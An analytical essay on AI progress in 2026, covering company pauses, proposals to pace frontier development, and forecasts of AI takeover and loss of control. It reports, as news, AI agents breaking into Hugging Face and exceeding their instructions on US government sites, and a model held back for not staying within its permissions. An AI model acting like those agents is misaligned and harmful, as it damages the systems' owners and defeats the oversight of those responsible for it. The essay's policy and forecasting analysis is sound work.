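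The discoveries that came to light at the end of November are harder to deal with. Anthropic published results on an attack against lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. Outside cryptographers found that the attack did not break the American standards, and within three days the US standards agency said it remained confident in them. That same week, unpublished findings about cryptography now in use led three US government bodies to call for a faster switch to quantum-resistant methods. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, joined the call (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #197*). In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their findings.

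The companies told the government, the public heard only what it needed to know, and the advice was clear. But replacing the encryption in banks, phones and government systems takes years. Secrecy allows time for this only until somebody else makes the same discoveries, possibly with an open model. Even replacing all of it would not protect messages that an attacker had already copied.

### Slowing down as a repair

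Each of these responses dealt with the effects of one advance. A deliberate slowdown would give people more time to respond to every advance. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

OpenAI twice slowed down on its own. It paused training of its most advanced models after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had moved resources to safety. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites over the summer. In one case, they collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. A few hours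 later, OpenAI paused training again and promised to resume only once it had more safeguards (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Three days later, it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had become more persistent but did not stay within its permissions reliably enough (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, in mid-November.

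These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a while without losing its position. But the response came late. The public learned of the summer's incidents only in late September. At the time, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

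A pause by one company also does little if its rivals continue. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with other companies. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement would be hard to reach. Soon afterwards Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and safety talks with China alongside continued limits on chip exports.

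In late November Amodei turned this into an outline for a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as neither possible nor desirable, and proposes five measures:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, this would include models they use only internally.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models and could block a training run as well as a release.
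- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do.
- A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- An agency would stop models that reached a certain level of ability without matching safeguards.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period. If a company produces a much stronger model every 90 days and does nothing useful during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 104 days and slow progress by 13%. A 60-day wait would slow it by 40%, and a 90-day wait would halve it, cancelling the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic. In practice the company would carry on with other research while it waited, so the effect would be smaller.

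The plan has two kinds of opponents. President Trump had said in September, after meeting China's president, that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China. His adviser David Sacks called the November proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that a company would help write rules that protect it from competitors. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a cold reception outside Anthropic. Other critics want regulation but don't trust the plan's author. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially on the advice of a company that is winning the race and preparing to go public.

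The charge of self-interest is partly true, since rich companies can more easily afford costly rules. But a power to block training would affect the leading companies first, including Anthropic, so the plan isn't simply a way to protect Anthropic's lead. OpenAI's essay, published the same day, also calls for limits that rise only as safeguards improve. Parekh observes that the essay gives the government no role and includes no waiting period or enforcement.

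Hardly any of this is binding yet. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that calls for several layers of controls, outside evaluators and company board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. The United States and China also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A federal executive order on AI did not require the tests Amodei asked for in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). California passed a safety law in 2025, New York has a similar bill, and Amodei wants to strengthen both.

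Congress may do more. The Democrats won both houses in November and take over in January 2027, and Parekh writes that Democratic senators are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. It would need the President's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, hopes that the threat of a veto will produce a modest law. If vetoes blocked every bill until the next president took office in January 2029, the delay would be 25 months from December 2026. At twice the old pace, AI would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in more than four years.

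### Does repair keep up?

Incremental repair requires that no single mistake is ruinous. The 2026 cases easily meet this condition, since nobody has linked any of them to a mass-casualty disaster. Mistakes must also be detected early and be reversible, and the cases meet these conditions less well.

| Case | Did people notice in time? | Could anyone undo the damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Yes, before release | Yes, Anthropic controlled access |
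| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes, before release | No, anyone can keep a copy |
| Autumn cyberattacks | Only after many breaches | Partly, but stolen data stay stolen |
| HAWK | Yes, before anyone used it | Yes, within a day |
| Cryptography now in use | Apparently, before any known attack | Slowly, and not for messages already copied |
| OpenAI's agents | Partly, but the public heard weeks or months later | Mostly, the known damage was small |

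Companies that controlled the dangerous system responded within days or weeks. Governments produced warnings and voluntary agreements within months, but no legislature passed a binding limit on the pace of AI in response to the events of 2026. There is therefore much stronger evidence for incremental repair by companies than by law. Relying on companies is fragile, because they choose what to disclose and can change their minds when a rival gets ahead.

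The record is also too favourable in one respect, because it contains only dangers that somebody noticed. Nearly all of them concern computers, where a repair can spread as fast as an attack, and none involves an engineered disease. A run of successful repairs also doesn't show how many more faults people could handle. Suppose serious faults appear at a rate of 10 a month, the rate doubles every year, and people can fix 20 a month. For the first year they fix everything and the record looks perfect. By the end of the second year about 110 faults are waiting, and by the end of the third about 560.

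A failure of this kind would have visible signs. The same sort of incident would recur after it had supposedly been fixed. Organisations would take longer to install fixes than developers took to release new models. A company that had paused training would resume without the safeguards it had promised because a competitor had overtaken it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance which developments should trigger a revision of plans based on slower progress. One of their triggers is AI having substantially automated more than half of AI research. They warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI advances as quickly as some company leaders expect.

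Some failures would be harder to see. If people approved AI-written code without reading it, and AI reviewers missed the same errors as the AI that wrote it, the usual measures could look good for years. Cyberattacks would show sooner whether repair is keeping up. It would be catching up if Japan's breach reports fell back towards 200 a month by autumn 2027 despite the release of better open models, and falling behind if they kept rising while the agencies repeated the same advice.

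## What probability each side can defend

Almost nobody has published a probability that the world will muddle through. Most published forecasts are about when AI will reach some level of ability, and a few are about takeover or extinction. Using these forecasts to estimate the probability of muddling through requires further assumptions about what would happen next, and those assumptions can change the estimate more than the forecasts do.

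### Kokotajlo and Erdil

In late November, Patel interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who is more sceptical of very fast progress (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). They disagree mainly about the probability that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel gives the probabilities in round numbers, as above 50% for Kokotajlo and about 20% for Erdil. Erdil said 10 to 20% over the next three years, which runs to late 2029, so his figure for the shorter period should be slightly lower.

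Erdil doubts that software alone could drive the feedback loop very far. That would require AI to get more and more out of the same chips and real-world data, until it made about ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence is too weak to give this a high probability. Kokotajlo considers it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects the weaknesses of current models, such as how much data they need to learn, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

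Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that people will probably lose control of AI unless AI companies slow down substantially. He and Erdil also discussed how well AI outside human control would treat people, and how much the pleasant behaviour of current models proves about that. How AI would treat people matters at least as much for muddling through as the date of an intelligence explosion.

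Erdil does not expect AI to stay limited for long either. His median date for full automation is 2040, so we cannot assume his 20% still holds for 2050.

### What the other numbers measure

Paul Christiano has given some of the few estimates that directly concern the end of muddling through. He told Patel that the chance of an AI takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that a week earlier he had called a takeover within three years a high risk. Mowshowitz also attributes to him an estimate of a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can, but this is an undated paraphrase, so it is not comparable with the 10%.

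In his forecasts on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives his own estimate for the superhuman AI researcher that the AI Futures Project expects in 2027.

| Forecaster | Event | Period and conditions | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | Explosion leading to AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | About 20% |
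| Kokotajlo | Explosion leading to AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | Above 50% |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | Before 2028, without a substantial slowdown | 35% to 65% |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | In 2027 | Somewhat below 50% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | Within a year, without a slowdown | About 33% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Within a year | About 10% |
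| Alexander | AGI | By 2027, 2034 and 2045, without a pause or nuclear war | 25%, 50% and 75% |
| Alexander | AI does half of knowledge-work jobs | Within 3 and 10 years of AGI | 25% and 50% |

Only the takeover estimate is about losing control. Someone who accepts all the other estimates could still expect muddling through to last if people keep control of the new systems and use them no faster than institutions allow.

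Surveys of experts have a similar limitation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey in which a panel rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would matter about as much as electricity, 24% as much as agriculture, and 11% as much as the rise of humans, which leaves 30% for smaller effects. The scale measures only the size of the effect, so a permanent dictatorship could rank as high as an end to poverty. The 59% total for the first two categories is therefore not an estimate of the chance of muddling through, even though those categories sound like it.

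In another result from the same panel, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid and 28% to say it had been slow. These figures are predicted shares of a vote, not probabilities of rapid or slow progress. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

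### Public forecasts of the five worlds

The closest thing to a direct forecast of muddling through is the combined probability of Futurama and AI-Dystopia, the two worlds in which AI transforms society but civilisation recognisably continues. Metaculus has a question on which of the five worlds will exist on 1 January 2050. Manifold covers the same list, including in *Which AI future will we get?*, for which two snapshots are available.

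| Forecast | Futurama | AI-Dystopia | Both | Singularia | Paperclipalypse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 230 forecasters, 2025 | 27% | 25% | 52% | 20% | 17% |
| Manifold, larger market | 36% | 9% | 45% | 38% | 7% |
| Manifold, smaller market, one snapshot | 36% | 9% | 45% | 19% | 30% |
| Manifold, smaller market, another snapshot | 38% | 18% | 56% | 34% | 9% |

In a later Metaculus snapshot, 245 forecasters gave the two middle worlds a combined probability of 56%. The combined figure stays between 45% and 56%, but the probability of extinction in the smaller market differs by a factor of more than three between snapshots.

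That stability is mildly reassuring, but none of these forecasts is strong evidence. The Metaculus readings are from 2025, before AI's main results in mathematics and before METR's report. The Manifold markets run until 2150, and the creator of the smaller one calls it as much an opinion poll as a prediction market. AI-Dystopia includes tyrannies that nobody could ever remove, which do not count as muddling through. If they made up a quarter of AI-Dystopia, the first Metaculus figure would fall from 52% to 46%. One Manifold trader considered AI-Dystopia the most likely stable outcome if AI stays at a middling level, because a dictatorship could have an AI rule for it forever. The same trader thought Futurama was overrated because they doubted that everyone would permanently stop working towards superintelligence.

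### What an explosion would do to the odds

A simple calculation turns Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts into probabilities of muddling through. Suppose that muddling through lasts until the start of 2029 with a probability of 95% if there is no intelligence explosion, and 20% if there is one. Both figures are only illustrations. If p is the probability of an explosion, the total is:

(1 − p) × 95% + p × 20%

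Erdil's 20% probability of an explosion implies an 80% chance (76% + 4%) that muddling through lasts until 2029. Kokotajlo said only that his probability was above 50%. If it were 55%, the chance would be 54% (43% + 11%), so he too could consistently think that muddling through will probably last until then. On these assumptions, the chance falls below 50% only if the probability of an explosion exceeds 60%.

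The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Chance of surviving an explosion | Chance of lasting without one | Total with Erdil's 20% | Total with 55% for Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 46% |
| 50% | 95% | 86% | 70% |
| 80% | 95% | 92% | 87% |
| 20% | 85% | 72% | 49% |
| 20% | 99% | 83% | 56% |

The chance that muddling through would survive an explosion matters most. Raising it from 5% to 80% adds 41 points to Kokotajlo's total, whereas replacing his probability of an explosion with Erdil's adds only 26. If both used 80%, their totals would differ by 5 points. Yet forecasters have put far more work into predicting when an explosion would happen than what would follow it.

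This number could reasonably be well above 20% for a date as early as 2029. An explosion that began in November 2028 would have had only weeks to change anything outside the companies. It might also fade after producing a few years' worth of progress, or leave people in control of systems that still needed factories and clinical trials to transform the world.

Christiano's estimates point the other way. If AI development proceeds at full speed, he gives a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year and significantly more than a 10% chance of takeover. If takeover requires superintelligence, the chance of takeover within that year, given superintelligence, must be well over 30%. A benevolent superintelligence could also end muddling through by quickly solving humanity's main problems. Given both possibilities, a 20% chance of muddling through is a reasonable guess for someone who expects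 a large intelligence explosion soon, but too low for someone who expects a small or late one.

### Why the period matters

Even a small yearly risk adds up over decades. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that a state of affairs ends, given that it has lasted so far. If h never changes, the chance of lasting t years is (1 − h)^t. For muddling through, h has to include good endings as well as bad ones. There are 23 years between the start of 2027 and the start of 2050, so the chance that muddling through lasts that whole period is (1 − h)^23.

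| Hazard rate per year | Lasts 10 years | Lasts until 2050 | Lasts 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 79% | 61% |
| 2% | 82% | 63% | 36% |
| 3% | 74% | 50% | 22% |
| 5% | 60% | 31% | 8% |
| 10% | 35% | 9% | Under 1% |

Anyone who thinks muddling through will more likely than not last until 2050 is therefore committed to an average hazard rate below about 3% a year. Christiano's 10% risk of takeover was for a single year. If it applied every year, muddling through would have only a 9% chance of reaching 2050, but there is no reason to expect a constant rate. If the rate were 10% for five years and 1% afterwards, the chance would be 49%.

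Uncertainty about the rate also makes long survival more likely than the average rate suggests. Suppose someone thinks rates of 1% and 10% are equally likely. The average rate, 5.5%, would give a 27% chance of lasting until 2050. The correct method is to average the survival chances at the two rates, 79% and 9%, which gives 44%.

Alexander's forecasts allow a separate estimate. He defines a point of no return, after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. He gives a 25% chance that it comes within 3 years of AGI, 50% within 10 years and 75% within 50. If this gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, and the probability is spread evenly between his dates, the chance of passing that point before 2050 is about 41%. If an early AGI always comes with a short gap, the chance is about 53%. That leaves a probability of roughly 47 to 59% that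 muddling through could last until 2050.

However, Alexander's most likely scenario has AGI in 2031 and the point of no return in the late 2030s or early 2040s, so muddling through would end before 2050. His probability that it lasts longer comes from the later dates he also considers possible.

His numbers leave much less room for muddling through by 2100. He gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems past the point of no return will want to eliminate the human population. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential, which adds 24 percentage points. He also gives a 40% chance that life in 2100 will look like utopia to the people living it. If AI has passed the point of no return by then and these outcomes don't overlap, 16% remains for everything else, including muddling through. More would remain if AI had not yet passed that point.

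The table repeats the earlier calculation for other forecasters, with 2050 as the end date. It starts with the chance that AI able to do nearly all knowledge work arrives before then. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with 2047 as the median year if so. That implies about a 40% chance before 2050. Erdil's median of 2040 implies more than 50%, so the table uses 60%. Alexander gives 75% by 2045, and the table uses 90% for someone with views like Kokotajlo's. If no such AI arrives, the table assumes an 85% chance of muddling through. The other 15% covers engineered pandemics, lasting tyrannies and the possibility that AI changes too little to count.

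| Chance of such AI before 2050 | If muddling through has a 10% chance of surviving it | 20% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55% | 59% | 71% |
| 60% | 40% | 46% | 64% |
| 75% | 29% | 36% | 59% |
| 90% | 18% | 27% | 54% |

These rows use different definitions, so small differences between them mean little, and the columns matter more. If muddling through has a 50% chance of lasting until 2050 after such AI arrives, it is more likely than not in every row. If that chance is 10%, only the superforecasters' dates make it more likely than not.

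### Forecasts that leave out a slowdown

Many forecasts deliberately ignore the possibility that people will slow AI down. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say their dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This assumption makes sense in a warning, because it tells people what will happen if they do nothing. But it makes the forecasts a poor guide to whether the world will muddle through, since a negotiated slowdown can count as muddling through.

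Suppose Kokotajlo's 55% assumes no slowdown, the chance of a slowdown is 30%, and muddling through would have a 95% chance of lasting until 2029 if there were a slowdown. His total would then rise from 54% to 66%.

A slowdown makes a larger difference by 2050. Alexander gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause before AI passes the point of no return, and thinks it could provide 20 to 50 more years. By a pause he mainly means slow, monitored development, with time to test each generation of models. If the American government wanted a pause today, he thinks talks would have only a 15% chance of success. Much of the 40% depends on a change of government or a disaster that frightens people as much as the September 11 attacks did. He gives an even chance of such a disaster before the point of no return. If a treaty followed, that would be a painful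 form of muddling through.

A pause has dangers of its own. Alexander estimates that in 30 years without stronger AI, humanity would have a 5% chance of destroying itself with biological weapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through social decline. If these risks are independent, humanity would have about an 86% chance of avoiding all three.

He keeps his estimate of extinction or something similar near 20% despite the chance of a pause, partly because a pause mostly postpones the danger, perhaps by centuries. But a pause can make muddling through more likely in a forecast with a fixed end date. If the forecast ends in 2050 and a pause delays superintelligence from 2035 to 2060, the world has muddled through for the period of the forecast, however badly things go afterwards. Someone who gives muddling through a high probability for this reason should say so, because the forecast is then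 compatible with a catastrophe ten years after it ends.

It is hard to tell whether 40% is too high. OpenAI has paused training on its own, and Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it. But Constantin reports that he admits few people share his view. Alexander also expects pauses mainly if AI develops slowly enough for warnings to appear, so someone who expects an explosion in 2027 should use a lower figure, perhaps 20%.

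### How good the forecasters have been

Most past forecasts of AI's abilities underestimated the pace of progress. Todd scored his own formal forecasts and found that three came within his stated range, while the two that missed were much too slow. He had predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and it reached 53% a year early. He had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027. Only company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and not by much. When they predicted a development within six months, a forecast of six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate.

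Even recent forecasts have lagged behind AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey in April and May 2026, the median member of each of the three groups expected AI to complete software tasks that take a human expert three to four hours, with 80% reliability, by December. According to Todd, AI had already reached three hours in April.

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later after its April 2025 scenario, then earlier again in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and the August update give median dates for an "automated coder", an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it.

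| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Revisions in both directions suggest that the group responds to evidence. They also show that no single date deserves much confidence. Kokotajlo's median moved about two years in seven months, and in August Lifland's 80% range still ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The group itself estimated that events had moved at 70 to 90% of the pace described in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which is impressive for a scenario that many readers considered extreme.

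Sceptics have also revised their forecasts. In 2025, Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* said that Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu expected AGI in 2045 or later and considered an intelligence explosion implausible. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is now 2040, and he no longer considers the chance of an intelligence explosion negligible.

The direction of these changes is less informative than it looks. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* compares forecasters with good records who have published several dates. It shows that only Todd moved his forecast earlier during 2025, while everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Forecasters who read the same reports and each other's posts do not provide independent evidence. Mowshowitz suspects that many of the November revisions were late reactions to what the companies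 had been saying for months, and worries that some people are now overreacting.

Someone who shared Erdil's 20% probability of an explosion before 2029 would raise it to 33% if they thought the unexpectedly fast progress was twice as likely if an explosion is coming by then as if it isn't. The chance that muddling through lasts until 2029 would fall from 80% to 67%. But Erdil's 20% probably already takes this progress into account, in which case it needs no correction.

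None of this is strong evidence about society. People on both sides correctly predicted a mostly unchanged economy, but that is fairly easy over 18 months. No one has a track record of predicting when humanity loses control of AI, because it could happen only once. If one forecaster puts the annual risk of losing control at 10% and another at 1%, each year without it multiplies the odds in the second forecaster's favour by only 1.1, so doubling them would take more than seven such years. The record on benchmarks is a good reason to take Kokotajlo's dates seriously, but it provides almost no support for his claim that people would then probably lose control. Similarly, a correct forecast about employment in 2026 does not show that institutions could cope with superintelligence.

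### The two ranges

For the period up to the start of 2029, someone who expects muddling through to last can defend a probability of about 80 to 90%. This requires a 10 to 20% chance of an explosion and at least a 20% chance that muddling through survives one. A critic can defend roughly 30 to 55%. The upper end requires only Kokotajlo's forecast and the same 20% chance of survival. The lower end requires a 70% chance of an explosion so early and so large that muddling through almost never survives it.

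A defender of muddling through can justify a probability of about 45 to 70% for the period up to 2050. The top of this range assumes a 40% chance that AI able to do nearly all knowledge work arrives by then, and an even chance that muddling through continues if it does. The bottom assumes arrival dates like Erdil's and a 20% chance that muddling through continues. A critic can justify about 20 to 40%, assuming a 90% chance that such AI arrives, a 10 to 20% chance that muddling through continues after it does, and at most a 20% chance of a long slowdown. At the top of the critic's range, muddling through could still be the most likely outcome, depending on how the list of outcomes divides the remaining probability.

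If the same critic gave a long slowdown a 40% chance, as Alexander does, the probability of muddling through until 2050 would rise to between 45% and 50%, reaching the lower end of the defender's range. But nearly all of the increase would come from expecting people to act on the critic's warning.
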